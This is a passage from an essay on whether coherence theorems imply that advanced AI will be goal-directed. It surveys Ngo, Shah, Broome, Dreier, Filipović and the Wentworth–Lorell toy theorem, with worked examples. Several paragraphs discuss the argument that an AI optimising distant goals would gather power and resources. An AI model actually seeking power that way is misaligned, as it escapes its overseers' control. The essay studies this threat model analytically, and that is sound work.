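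We can choose a utility function to fit whatever behaviour we saw, as in Shah's construction. For the taxi passenger, this function assigns 1 to every trajectory in which she takes her three rides and 0 to all others.

Every continuation of the three rides has utility 1, so we can't use this function to predict whether the passenger will now go home or set off again. Ngo regards this as a decisive objection to any trajectory-based claim that advanced agents will appear coherent. Such a claim would be true, but it wouldn't rule out any behaviour.

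No theorem requires an agent's preferences to be about states, and Ngo thinks preferences about trajectories are a more plausible model of people. So even if defining coherence in terms of preferences about states worked, someone would still have to argue that advanced AIs will be coherent in that sense. Ngo wasn't aware of any compelling argument that they will be.

### Indifference and strange beliefs

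The state definition also has loopholes. Ngo hadn't yet said how a coherent agent should choose between equally good options, and the natural answer is that it may choose any of them. An agent that is indifferent between all states can then do anything without being incoherent. If the taxi passenger doesn't care where she is or how much money she has, her three inequalities all become 0 ≥ 0. Ngo doubts that superintelligent machines will be indifferent to most of what they do, so we might exclude preferences with too much indifference. We would then have to decide how much indifference to allow.

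A commenter replied that indifference is extremely rare. If we draw a reward function at random from any continuous distribution, the probability that two trajectories from the same state tie for optimal is zero. The commenter wrote that this makes excluding indifference a little less subjective, but not wholly objective, and that it doesn't help with the other problems.

The reply is weaker than it sounds, because real goals don't resemble goals drawn at random. Robert, the hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives, is indifferent between any two budgets that save the same number of people. Ties also arise because Ngo assumes that later steps count as much as earlier ones. An agent with two places to visit will therefore often be indifferent about which to visit first, whatever value it gives to each.

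Uncertainty opens another loophole, because real agents have imperfect information and we can only require them to do what is best according to their beliefs. Ngo argues that we can't deduce those beliefs from behaviour or, in general, read them off from an agent's internal workings. (Whether we can infer beliefs and desires together is a separate question.) The best definition he can find counts an agent as coherent if some initial beliefs, updated by the rules of probability, and some coherent preferences would make all its actions look best to it. But any finite set of actions meets this definition, because there are always some initial beliefs that would make those actions look best.

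The passenger shows how easy this is. Suppose she cares only about money and believes that a $300 prize may be waiting at the end of one of her next three rides. She gives each ride a 33% chance of leading to the prize, and a 1% chance that there is no prize. The expected prize from the first ride is 0.33 × 300 = $99, which is more than the $50 fare. If she finds nothing, the chance for the second ride rises to 0.33/0.67, or about 49%, and the expected prize to about $148. If she finds nothing again, the chance for the third rises to 0.33/0.34, or about 97%, and the expected prize to about $291. If there is no prize, she pays for all three rides and ends up $150 poorer, even though she updated her beliefs correctly each time.

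Most people would call her initial beliefs absurd. Ngo considers requiring them to be "reasonable", but points out that the word is vague and that people don't agree on what it means.

### Nobody returns to the same state

Ngo's last objection to the state definition is that the passenger never really gets back to where she started. She may be sunburnt, or have spent a few minutes of the journey editing a blog post. At the very least, she is older and has new memories, and the sun has moved. In the first version of the essay, he calls her final state F′ to distinguish it from F. The three inequalities then become

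V(J) − V(F) ≥ 50,

V(B) − V(J) ≥ 50,

V(F′) − V(B) ≥ 50.

The inequalities now add up to V(F′) − V(F) ≥ 150, which is not a contradiction. Every choice an agent makes is between new possible states, so no series of choices can prove that its preferences are circular.

We could leave memories out of the state, as researchers often do, so that an agent can return to a state it was in before. But then an agent that leaves a good place, looks at a bad one and comes back would count as incoherent, even if it left to find out what the other place was like. Ngo therefore thinks that discussions of coherence have to include memories. A few bits of information can be extremely valuable, so two states that differ only slightly in what the agent remembers may deserve very different treatment.

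When we judge people's preferences, we usually ignore small differences between outcomes. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would take this as evidence of incoherent preferences. Strictly speaking, the offers are different, because accepting the second one leads to having an ice cream and remembering an earlier refusal. We also assume that people don't care about the exact pattern of static on a television or the timing of rustling leaves. But the VNM axioms allow an agent to care enormously about such things. Philosophers have proposed rules for when two outcomes should count as the same, but any such rule would have to come from outside the axioms.

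### What Ngo would use instead

To make Yudkowsky's claim substantial under the state definition, Ngo has to add several qualifications. The agent must be coherent about outcomes as humans would categorise them, using the features that humans consider important but leaving out those that extend over time. The revised version adds that the agent must have reasonable initial beliefs and not be indifferent between too many options. But the coherence theorems are mathematical and don't apply to terms as loose as "important" and "reasonable".

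Ngo therefore recommends replacing formal coherence with Shah's notion of goal-directedness for predicting real behaviour. Shah's notion is openly subjective and doesn't exclude any of the goals that people actually have. With this change, anyone who predicts that advanced AI will be goal-directed loses the apparent support of a theorem and has to give other reasons.

One commenter thought that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. He argued that we obviously don't expect a superintelligent machine to be predictably stupid in the way Yudkowsky describes, whether or not anyone can formalise this, so it hardly matters that the passenger comes home slightly older. He took the author's book more seriously, because it shows that agents can care about more than states. But he thought they can't care about arbitrary trajectories, or some of them would be visibly stupid. The right class of preferences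 must therefore lie somewhere in between, and he guessed that the VNM theorem would still have worrying implications for it. Another commenter, Wei Dai, tried to define such a class precisely by grouping together trajectories that no optimisation process would distinguish.

Ngo answered that nobody had shown the theorem has important implications where its assumptions are false. Whether an action is stupid also depends on the agent's goals. If an agent has a rule it will not break, its best strategy may be to do what looks like a violation of the axioms. He accepted that the commenter's guess was suggestive, but thought it fell far short of showing that advanced AIs will ruthlessly maximise some simple utility function.

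The guess is more plausible for agents with distant goals. Another commenter observed that the further away an agent's goal is, and the more its actions are only means to that goal, the more it should look as though it cares about states. Byrnes similarly argues that an agent acting optimally on preferences about the world in ten years will probably gather power and resources, whatever its exact preferences are. An agent that cares only about the next five seconds will do much less of this, especially if its preferences change every five seconds. These are reasons to expect particular agents to look coherent about states, but they depend on what the agents want, which the axioms don't specify.

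Ngo returned to the subject two years later in a comment on Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace had argued that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can find some that fit its behaviour. Ngo replied that she hadn't explained what those internal features are, and that her closest attempt defined preferences by the behaviour they tend to produce. He thought the argument needed an account of what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser of expected utility, more than it needed stronger reasons to expect machines to become such agents.

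Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they run out. One could prove theorems about health points in certain games, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, liked the analogy but drew the opposite lesson. He argued that if someone proved that doctors could best decide which patients to treat first by assigning health points, that would be a great advance, even if the proof took the concept of damage for granted. Ngo agreed that the numbers might help doctors set priorities, and compared this to the way economists use utilities. But Ngo thought a doctor who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would learn little about how livers work, and that people who use utilities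 to think about designing AI are making the same mistake.

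## When do two outcomes count as the same?

The axioms don't specify when two outcomes count as the same. Philosophers were arguing about this long before Ngo pointed out that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. Their examples are simpler than his because they don't depend on the passage of time. The best-known example, from John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991), is a holiday that seems better or worse depending on which other holiday is on offer.

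### Maurice's holidays

Broome, a philosopher and economist, imagines a traveller called Maurice. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, Maurice chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Given a choice between staying at home and Rome, he stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering. He appears to prefer home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home, which violates transitivity.

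Maurice has an explanation. He thinks that staying at home when he could be in the mountains would be cowardly, and he doesn't want to be a coward. Going to Rome instead wouldn't be cowardly, because it would make him look cultured. So for him "home" covers two outcomes: staying at home having refused Rome, which we can write as Hr, and staying at home having refused mountaineering, or Hm. His preferences are then

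Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm.

His preferences no longer form a circle, and the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent them. Philosophers use the term "reindividuation" for describing outcomes in more detail until the agent's preferences satisfy the axiom.

Most people find Maurice reasonable, but distinguishing outcomes more finely can also make an unreasonable person's preferences transitive. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) describes an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He simply hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen and likes it when he could have Renault, though he has no theory about the companies. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences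 are transitive too.

We can do this for any pattern of choices. Ten options make 45 pairs, so if we split each option according to what it is paired with, we get 90 outcomes, each of which appears in only one pair. We can then assign 1 to every outcome the agent chooses and 0 to every outcome it rejects. Only about one pattern in ten million fits a ranking of the original ten options, but every pattern fits a ranking of the 90 outcomes, so transitivity no longer rules anything out. Shah's all-purpose utility function does the same with trajectories.

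### Broome's dilemma

Broome used Maurice against a popular view of rationality that goes back to David Hume, who wrote that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome defines a Humean as someone who believes no preference is irrational on its own. An extreme Humean accepts any combination of preferences too, while a moderate Humean thinks some combinations are irrational. For example, someone who would rather be in Rome than in Venice, and doesn't care which train she takes, shouldn't prefer the train to Venice. Preferences also shouldn't run in circles. Decision theory suits the moderate Humean because its axioms allow people to want anything, as long as their preferences are consistent with each other.

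The axioms restrict an agent's preferences only if we limit either how finely outcomes can be split or what preferences the agent can have between the split outcomes. Broome offers a principle for each. Under his principle of individuation, we count two outcomes as different when they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other, and as the same otherwise. Under his requirement of indifference, we can split outcomes as finely as we like, but the agent must be indifferent between any two that don't differ in such a way.

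Herb's case shows how the two rules work. He cares only about his return, and Fiat shares will pay the same whatever he turned down to buy them. By the first rule, there is one Fiat outcome, and his preferences are circular. By the second, there are two Fiat outcomes, but he must be indifferent between them. He prefers the first Fiat outcome to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the second Fiat outcome. Transitivity then implies that he prefers the first Fiat outcome to the second, so he violates the requirement to be indifferent. Broome regards the two rules as essentially the same condition.

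A moderate Humean can't accept either rule without ceasing to be a Humean. Both imply that it would be irrational for Herb to prefer one way of owning Fiat shares to the other, whatever his other preferences are, and she holds that no single preference is irrational. But if she rejects both, any pattern of choices is permissible, and she becomes an extreme Humean.

Broome accepts the rules and gives up Humeanism. He calls a difference that makes a preference rational a justifier, and connects justifiers to how good the outcomes are. If staying at home really would be cowardly when Maurice could go mountaineering, then Hm is worse than Hr, and Maurice is entitled to treat them as different. This gives the axioms content again, but an onlooker can't apply them without first deciding what is good. Two travellers could make the same three choices and only one of them be rational, because staying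 at home instead of going mountaineering would be cowardly for that one but not for the other.

It is often hard to say what counts as a justifier. In Filipović's variation of the story, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly doing this after turning down a trip to real ones, so he goes mountaineering. Whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to split "home" in two depends on whether it makes staying at home worse. But that seems to depend on whether it is reasonable for Maurice to let a refused alternative affect him this way, which is what we were trying to find out. And if feeling silly counts, it is not obvious why Herb's hatred shouldn't, since both are unpleasant feelings about a particular pair of options.

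A theory of what is good also might not help the person who has to choose. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez considers reading the relation in the axioms as "is better than" instead of "is preferred to". According to the review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that the theory could then be used to assess new choices but not to guide action, because people can't use the betterness relation when they reason about what to do.

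### Preferences that no choice could reveal

In "Rational Preference" (1996), James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate Humean. He accepted fine distinctions between outcomes, such as the one between stealing $100 and being given it. But he thought Broome's rules were too strict, because Maurice can be rational even if nobody else approves of his reasons. For Dreier, it matters whether Maurice really has those reasons, and he proposed asking Maurice whether he chooses mountaineering over home because he cares about what he would be turning down. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, or had noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational.

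This makes transitivity a real constraint, because it now applies to preferences that Maurice could never act on. He can face only three of the six pairs among the four outcomes Hr, R, M and Hm: Hr against R, R against M, and M against Hm. For example, nobody can offer him a choice between mountaineering and "staying at home having refused Rome", because staying at home would then mean refusing mountaineering. Dreier calls preferences between such pairs non-practical and thinks that people can discover theirs by imagination, much as Maurice might ask himself whether he would rather stay at home than climb if there were nothing cowardly about it.

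Maurice prefers Hr to R and R to M, so transitivity requires him to prefer Hr to M. If he does, his preferences are consistent. If he would still rather go mountaineering even when staying home wouldn't be cowardly, his preferences are Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hr, which is circular despite splitting "home". An onlooker would observe the same three choices in both cases, because any violation must involve a non-practical preference, which never shows in what Maurice does.

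Someone who defines preferences in terms of choice can't use this test. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, discusses a definition common in economics books, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given a choice between them. On this definition, it makes little sense to ask whether Maurice prefers Hr to M. Broome's own rules have a similar problem, because they sometimes require indifference. As he points out, a person who is indifferent between two options still takes one of them, and by this definition she then counts as preferring it. He thinks the definition can be repaired, but a single choice won't show whether she was indifferent.

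Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that Dreier's test gives the wrong answer for some people. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses staying at home over Rome because being in Italy when she could have been at home makes her homesick. She may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home having refused Rome. If so, she fails the test that Maurice passed, although her reasons seem as good as his. A third traveller, Alanis, has all of Mauricette's reasons but is also so relieved at not being homesick in Rome that she would rather stay at home having refused Rome than go mountaineering. She passes the test, but the preference that lets her pass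 doesn't explain her choices.

A defender of Dreier could answer that for these two travellers we should have split "Rome" instead of "home". Mauricette's preferences would then be transitive, with Rome at the top when the alternative is mountaineering and at the bottom when it is home. Mamou anticipates something like this, and objects that people would have to check all their possible non-practical preferences to find out whether they were rational. If we split all three holidays, there are six outcomes and 15 pairs, 12 of which can never be choices and would need checking. With ten holidays, 3,960 pairs would need checking.

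Filipović's objection is more damaging, because Herb passes the test. Herb dislikes Fiat shares only when he could have bought Volkswagen, so he can honestly say that he prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. His other non-practical preferences are also consistent with transitivity. Dreier's version of transitivity therefore isn't empty, because a person can fail it by giving the wrong answers, but it doesn't rule out any pattern of actual choices.

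### Disappointment and the Allais choices

Changing which outcomes count as the same can remove apparent violations of independence as well as transitivity. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* reports Allais's choices with prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000. The problem is easiest to see in a lottery with 100 tickets, from which the player draws one at random.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
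|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A, the certain prize, to B, but prefer D to C, where the chances of winning are nearly equal and D's prize is larger. The same pattern appears in Yudkowsky's simplified version. These preferences violate independence, because A and B differ only on the first 11 tickets, and on those tickets A is identical to C and B is identical to D.

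We can confirm this with utilities. Let u($0) = 0 and u($500,000) = 1, and write x for u($2,500,000). Preferring A to B requires

1 > 0.10x + 0.89,

so x must be less than 1.1. Preferring D to C requires

0.10x > 0.11,

so x must be greater than 1.1. No value of x will do.

Now suppose that the player would be bitterly disappointed to draw ticket 1 in gamble B, knowing that she could have had $500,000 for certain. If she drew it in gamble D, she would be much less upset, because she would probably have won nothing anyway. So the $0 in B is really "$0 and disappointment", with a utility of −d instead of 0. The first condition becomes

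1 > 0.10x + 0.89 − 0.01d,

while the second stays the same. If x = 1.2 and d = 2, the expected utilities of A and B are 1 and 0.99, and those of C and D are 0.11 and 0.12. Both of her preferences now maximise expected utility.

Independence still holds, but it no longer connects the two choices. We got from the first pair of gambles to the second by replacing the $500,000 on tickets 12 to 100 with nothing. This was supposed to change only those tickets, but it also removed the certain prize, and with it the disappointment of drawing ticket 1.

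How plausible this is depends on x, the value the player places on the larger prize. When x = 1.2, d has to be greater than 1, so the disappointment must be worse than losing the whole benefit of $500,000. When x = 1.11, d only has to be greater than 0.1. If we knew x, we could ask whether she would really be that disappointed, but we can't work out x or d from the two choices alone. We also can't tell from them whether disappointment played any part, since someone who never dwells on what might have been could choose A and D because she likes guarantees.

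Leonard Savage, a statistician who had published his own axioms for expected utility, made choices that violated his theory and then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. He satisfied the axiom by changing his preferences, without redescribing the outcomes. The disappointed player also satisfies it, but she does so by redescribing the outcomes and keeping her preferences. Broome's rules would allow her redescription only if it is rational to care about this kind of disappointment, and Dreier would ask her whether she does care about it.

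### Sen's objection to consistency of choice

The economist Amartya Sen thought the difficulty lay in the idea of consistent choice itself. In one of his examples, a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever you leave. You take a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered both apples, you take the small one. Your choices form a cycle, but only because you are being polite.

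In another of his examples, there is one apple left in the basket at the end of dinner, and a guest has nothing because she doesn't want to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. This violates a standard condition that economists impose on choice: if someone picks an option from a set, she should still pick it after we remove an option she rejected. The guest would pick an apple when she could also have another apple or nothing, but she switches to nothing when we remove the other apple.

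R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had published a similar case in 1957. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frogs' legs. This is sensible if he has concluded from the frogs' legs that the restaurant has a good chef, who can be trusted with a steak. The guest cares about manners, so for her taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two. The customer wants a good meal from either menu, but the longer one changes his estimate of how likely he is to get it. We can therefore explain his choices by the change in his beliefs when he sees the menu, without splitting any outcomes. An onlooker who sees only what people order can't tell which explanation applies.

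Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of judging consistency on purely internal grounds "essentially confused". In his example of the guest, we can make her choices satisfy the standard condition by describing her options as "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two", but we know to do this only because we recognise good manners.

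Consistency is still useful if Sen is right. If we know that a shopper wants to spend as little as possible on identical tins of soup, we can catch her in a mistake. But we can do so only because we know her aim, and an observer who didn't know it would have to assume it. Sen also requires less of the observer than Broome does, because the observer needs to know what the chooser is trying to do but not whether she ought to want it.

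### Does the agent decide what the outcomes are?

Mamou thinks that Broome's dilemma disappears once we distinguish describing a decision problem from then applying decision theory to it. The theory assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook example about bets on the colour of a ball, the outcomes are sums of money. If the agent also enjoyed seeing a red ball, that description would be wrong. Maurice may likewise have three outcomes or four, depending on what matters to him. If three capture everything he cares about, his preferences are circular and irrational, but if he needs four, they are transitive.

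On this view, the choice between the two descriptions belongs to a separate theory of representation that nobody has yet worked out. Decision theory neither permits nor forbids reindividuation. Moderate Humeanism doesn't either, because it is a claim about preferences over outcomes that someone has already described. Mamou therefore thinks Broome made something like a category mistake when he asked a Humean to accept or reject his rules.

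The separation helps to explain an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981). They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one in three chance of saving everybody and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Most people preferred the first. But when the experimenters said instead that 400 people would die under the first response, and that there was a one in three chance that nobody would die under the second, most preferred the second. If outcomes are numbers of survivors, the two questions are identical and the answers contradict each other. Mamou points out that calling the answers contradictory means assuming that "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome to the people answering. Most of us would want to make that assumption, but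 it is an assumption about what those people care about or should care about.

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory might avoid the problem, because the fineness of the description makes no difference in it. The theory assigns a desirability to every proposition, and the desirability of a broad proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the narrower ones it contains, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that Maurice assigns 4 to staying at home without cowardice, 3 to going to Rome, 2 to mountaineering and 1 to staying at home as a coward. If he thinks staying at home has an even chance of being cowardly, then staying at home, described without further detail, has a desirability of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. He therefore ranks it between Rome and mountaineering, and his preferences don't form a circle.

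But whenever Maurice chooses whether to stay at home, he knows what he would be refusing, so the probability of cowardice is either 0 or 1. He compares 4 with 3 in one case and 1 with 2 in the other, which leads to exactly the choices we saw. Jeffrey's theory guarantees that the broad and narrow descriptions agree, but, as Mamou argues, we can't tell from it whether Maurice was evaluating the broad one or the narrow ones.

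Filipović replies that if the description is left to the agent, Herb's preferences again count as coherent. Herb cares a great deal whether his Fiat shares come at the expense of Renault or Volkswagen, so a complete description of what he cares about will include this. Filipović thinks the problem is that the agent's interests determine both how he ranks the outcomes and which outcomes there are. If he ranks something high in one comparison and low in another, he usually has a reason, and that reason is enough to make it two outcomes. A theory of representation could exclude some of his reasons, but it would then restrict what he may care about, which the Humean wanted to avoid.

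Other philosophers look for the answer in the agent's reasons. Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that people are moved by the properties of an outcome, so John can want to go to the cinema tonight because of the film and also not want to go because it will disappoint his mother. Dietrich and List (2009) developed a formal theory in which an agent's preferences depend on the reasons that motivate him and on how he weighs different combinations of them. Such a theory could treat Hr and Hm as different because cowardice is a motivating reason in only one of them. It would also distinguish Maurice from someone who chooses for no reason. But it places the difference between outcomes in the agent's mind, so motives as odd as Herb's would also make outcomes count as different.

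### Counting only what can change hands

Filipović would rather not split the outcomes. He proposes identifying them with things a person could choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of the alternatives. Staying at home is then one outcome, whatever alternatives Maurice had. Stolen money and gift money can still be different outcomes, since a person can have either kind regardless of the alternatives. Economists who test shoppers' choices usually use a similarly coarse description, in which the outcome is what ends up in the basket.

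Money pumps also work at this level. Suppose Maurice holds a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to stay at home instead. Then someone offers him mountaineering again. Refusing would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started, with less money. Splitting "home" made his preferences transitive but didn't prevent the loss. Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice, because the last offer turns Hr into Hm before he can respond. It is as though the dealer had stolen his shirt and sold it back to him, and rationality can't protect anybody from that. Filipović answers that the dealer needs no trick or secret information, only Maurice's preferences. If transitive preferences don't prevent this sort of loss, then avoiding it can't be the reason for having them.

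Of these proposals, Filipović's requires the least knowledge of the agent's mind. An onlooker still has to decide which features of a holiday or an apple to record, but he can then find the circle in Maurice's choices from behaviour alone, without knowing anything about courage or cowardice. Filipović accepts that transitivity is then no longer a universal requirement of rationality. He thinks that Maurice can reasonably have circular preferences, and that if all three holidays are good enough for him, he could take the first one he is offered and stop trading. An onlooker who adopted Filipović's proposal would therefore have no grounds for calling Maurice's preferences a mistake just because they were intransitive.

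## Which restrictions make coherence a claim that behaviour could refute?

Behaviour can refute a claim of coherence only if we limit in advance what the agent's utility may depend on. Filipović's rule, which counts only things that can change hands, is one such limit. In the debate about AI, researchers have looked for limits that don't require a list of goods. In the most precise proposal, utility depends only on the state of the world at some final time.

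### Values only at the end

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell consider a deterministic Markov decision process, where the current state and the chosen action fix the next state. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy may depend on the state and the time. The process stops at time T. A function u gives a value to each possible final state, and nothing earlier has any value of its own. If u gives every final state the same value, then every policy is optimal.

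The theorem is that some policies are optimal only if u is uniform, and that these are exactly those whose inconsistent choices link all the final states. A policy is inconsistent between X and Y if, at a given time, the agent could move to either X or Y from each of two states, and it moves to X from one and to Y from the other.

Suppose a visitor enters a building by the front door or the side door. From either door she can take the east corridor, which leads only to a room with an apple, or the west corridor, which leads only to a room with a banana. Her policy is to go east from the front door and west from the side door.

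The east corridor is worth V(east) = u(apple), and the west corridor is worth V(west) = u(banana). She goes east from the front door, which is optimal only if V(east) ≥ V(west), and west from the side door, which is optimal only if V(west) ≥ V(east). For both choices to be optimal, u(apple) must equal u(banana), and since there are no other final states, u is uniform. So no preference for one fruit over the other can justify her policy. If she had gone east from both doors, u(apple) = 1 and u(banana) = 0 would have justified that policy.

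Now suppose that the west corridor also leads to a cherry, which she always passes over for the banana. Her choices still require u(apple) = u(banana), but the cherry may be worth less. Setting u(apple) = u(banana) = 1 and u(cherry) = 0 justifies her policy, so she counts as coherent and indifferent between apples and bananas. In the general proof, each inconsistency likewise forces two final states to have equal value, which sorts the final states into groups. If only one group remains, u is uniform. If there are several, the agent's choices between groups never form a cycle, because a cycle would have merged them. We can then number the groups so that each of these choices favours the higher number, and use the numbers as values.

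The proof doesn't involve trades or anyone exploiting the agent. It also allows for small errors. If the policy comes within ε of the best achievable value, an inconsistent choice implies that the two values differ by at most about ε.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is an agent that can move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. This is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. But the theorem excludes very little here. With ten states, there are 10¹⁰ possible rules for the last step, since each state can lead to any of the ten. Every destination the agent uses has to tie for best, but a state it never moves to can be worth less. The theorem therefore excludes only the rules that use all ten states as destinations, because they require all ten to be equal in value. There are 10! = 3,628,800 of these, or about one in 2,800. If we forbade ties,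 every state would have to lead to the same destination, and only ten rules would remain. How much the theorem excludes therefore depends almost entirely on how much indifference we allow, which Ngo regarded as a subjective matter.

A claim of coherence would be easier to refute with more information about the agent, such as the complete set of policies it finds optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that some sets of policies can't be the complete optimal set for any reward function, because they imply incoherent preferences over states. An agent that was indifferent to everything would find every policy optimal, so "always stay put" could not be its only optimal policy. But an onlooker can't see which other policies the agent would have found equally good. Even to show that the visitor is incoherent, he has to know what she would do at both doors.

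### Rewards on the way

If we can choose rewards for the earlier steps freely, the theorem no longer rules out any policy, because we can reward whatever a policy does heavily enough to outweigh all later rewards. This is Shah's construction again. Suppose the apple is worth 1 and the banana 0, and we add a reward of 3 for going east from the front door or west from the side door. From the front door, the visitor's policy now earns 3 + 1 = 4, while going west would earn nothing. From the side door, it earns 3, while going east would earn 1. Rewards for the corridors alone would be enough here. If walking down the west corridor is worth 1 and so is the apple, both routes are worth 1 and her policy is optimal.

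In the comments, Wentworth accepted that the theorem could be extended to a few rewards along the way, as long as there was plenty of "empty space" between them. He and Lorell compare this to electric fields. We can produce any field by placing charges wherever we like, but the field in a vacuum obeys much stricter rules, which we can check without knowing where the charges are. Similarly, they think coherence restricts an agent's behaviour when the agent is pursuing something far away in time. An agent that violates coherence may still maximise a utility function, but mostly one about what is happening nearby in time.

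Like Ngo's state definition, this restriction excludes the goals of the author who wants a reader every year and the musician who wants to play the whole song.

One commenter asked why we should expect a superintelligent machine to belong to the restricted class. Wentworth said he used to answer that developers will train machines to use resources efficiently, because people care about resources and can easily measure their use. He now prefers to say that a machine that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as though it were maximising a function of distant things. The commenter agreed that such a machine would be more frightening, but thought it a large step from making long-term plans to being a relentless maximiser. An agent could have the preferences we want about resources and still leave many pairs of states unranked.

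Shah responded to a similar proposal by asking why an AI would have preferences about states of the world. If the reason is that people will want machines with goals, he already accepts that the machines will be goal-directed.

### When the final state contains a record

Suppose somebody stamps the visitor's ticket at the door. She can now reach either fruit with either stamp, which makes four final states. If an apple with a front-door stamp and a banana with a side-door stamp are worth 1, and the other two states are worth 0, her policy is the only optimal one. A commenter raised this objection with a similar building, and Wentworth agreed that the theorem requires different routes to merge into the same state. Routes never merge if every state contains its own history.

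Byrnes pointed out that the theorem is also trivial if the agent always starts in the same state and each final state has only one route to it. Any path the agent takes is then the best way to reach its final state. The reversibility of physics, which Ngo had set aside, suggests that the real world might be like this. A preference for never using one's little finger could in principle be restated as an absurdly long preference about the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. Byrnes considered this an irrelevant technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many routes lead to the same final state.

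Wentworth replied that the theorem assumes an agent who observes the entire state, and no real agent observes every molecule. This answers the objection, but it also means the theorem doesn't cover real agents. Covering them would require modelling their uncertainty about the state, and Wentworth and Lorell had already written that their proof fails under this kind of uncertainty. It no longer makes sense to assign values to earlier states, and the agent may have reasons to store information in the world for later use.

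It also doesn't help with the ticket, because anyone can read it. To call the visitor incoherent, we have to decide that the stamp makes no difference. Like Ngo, Shah thought the states would have to be very coarse and include only features that people care about. Even then, we need to know whether people want more or less of each feature. The trader who spent three cents to get her own apple back would pass the test if the state included her money, because constant swapping is optimal for someone who wants to end up with as few cents as possible.

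### Grouping trajectories that nobody would tell apart

In a comment on Ngo's essay, Wei Dai proposed keeping whole trajectories but grouping them into broader outcomes. Two trajectories would belong to the same outcome if and only if no optimisation process in the part of the universe we could affect is likely to distinguish between them. An optimisation process is anything that steers towards some results and away from others, such as a person, a company or a training algorithm.

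Suppose a robot makes ten twitches, each to the left or the right. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and probably nobody will ever care which one occurs. All 1,024 then count as the same outcome and must have the same utility. This rules out Shah's function, which would give a higher utility to the sequence the robot actually performed.

But the robot is not incoherent, because its sequence ties with the others and an agent may choose freely between ties. To find an inconsistency, we need a robot whose meaningless movements affect something that matters. For example, a robot might always be offered both an apple and a banana, and take the apple after twitching left but the banana after twitching right. Nobody cares about the twitch, so there are only two outcomes, and the robot's choices are consistent only if those outcomes are equally good. Dai's grouping makes different routes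 merge, as the theorem requires, without assuming that only the end matters. It also allows for the author's goal, since publishers and readers care whether people read books.

But it doesn't make Yudkowsky's taxi passenger incoherent. A taxi firm distinguishes a day with three rides from a day with none, so these are different outcomes, and a utility function may rank the three rides higher. How outcomes are grouped also depends on which goals exist. A machine built to perform one exact sequence of twitches would itself be an optimisation process with that sequence as its goal, so if such machines are likely, the sequence has to be a separate outcome.

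Ngo replied that the argument would then rest on facts about which goals to expect, as Shah had said of any claim about what people would build. Ngo did not think coherence arguments would help very much if we are going to argue from such facts. Dai answered that his grouping still gives Yudkowsky's prediction a reasonable meaning to which Shah's objection doesn't apply, and that the prediction might be interesting in itself.

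They also disagreed about the prediction's purpose. Shah thought it was meant to show that any intelligent machine must maximise expected utility, which would mean that people could influence a superintelligence only through its utility function. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky's condition was strong optimisation, not intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had described how a machine might have one without the other. Another reader added that Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would have undergone such optimisation. That is a forecast about how people will build AI, and Ngo's point applies to it too.

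### Preferring short explanations

Another approach is to allow any utility function but ask whether it helps us predict the agent. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez suggests that a system seems goal-directed to us if our best way of predicting it is to model it as maximising expected utility. "Best" might mean taking the least time and effort. We could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually easier to ask what we would do if we were trying to win.

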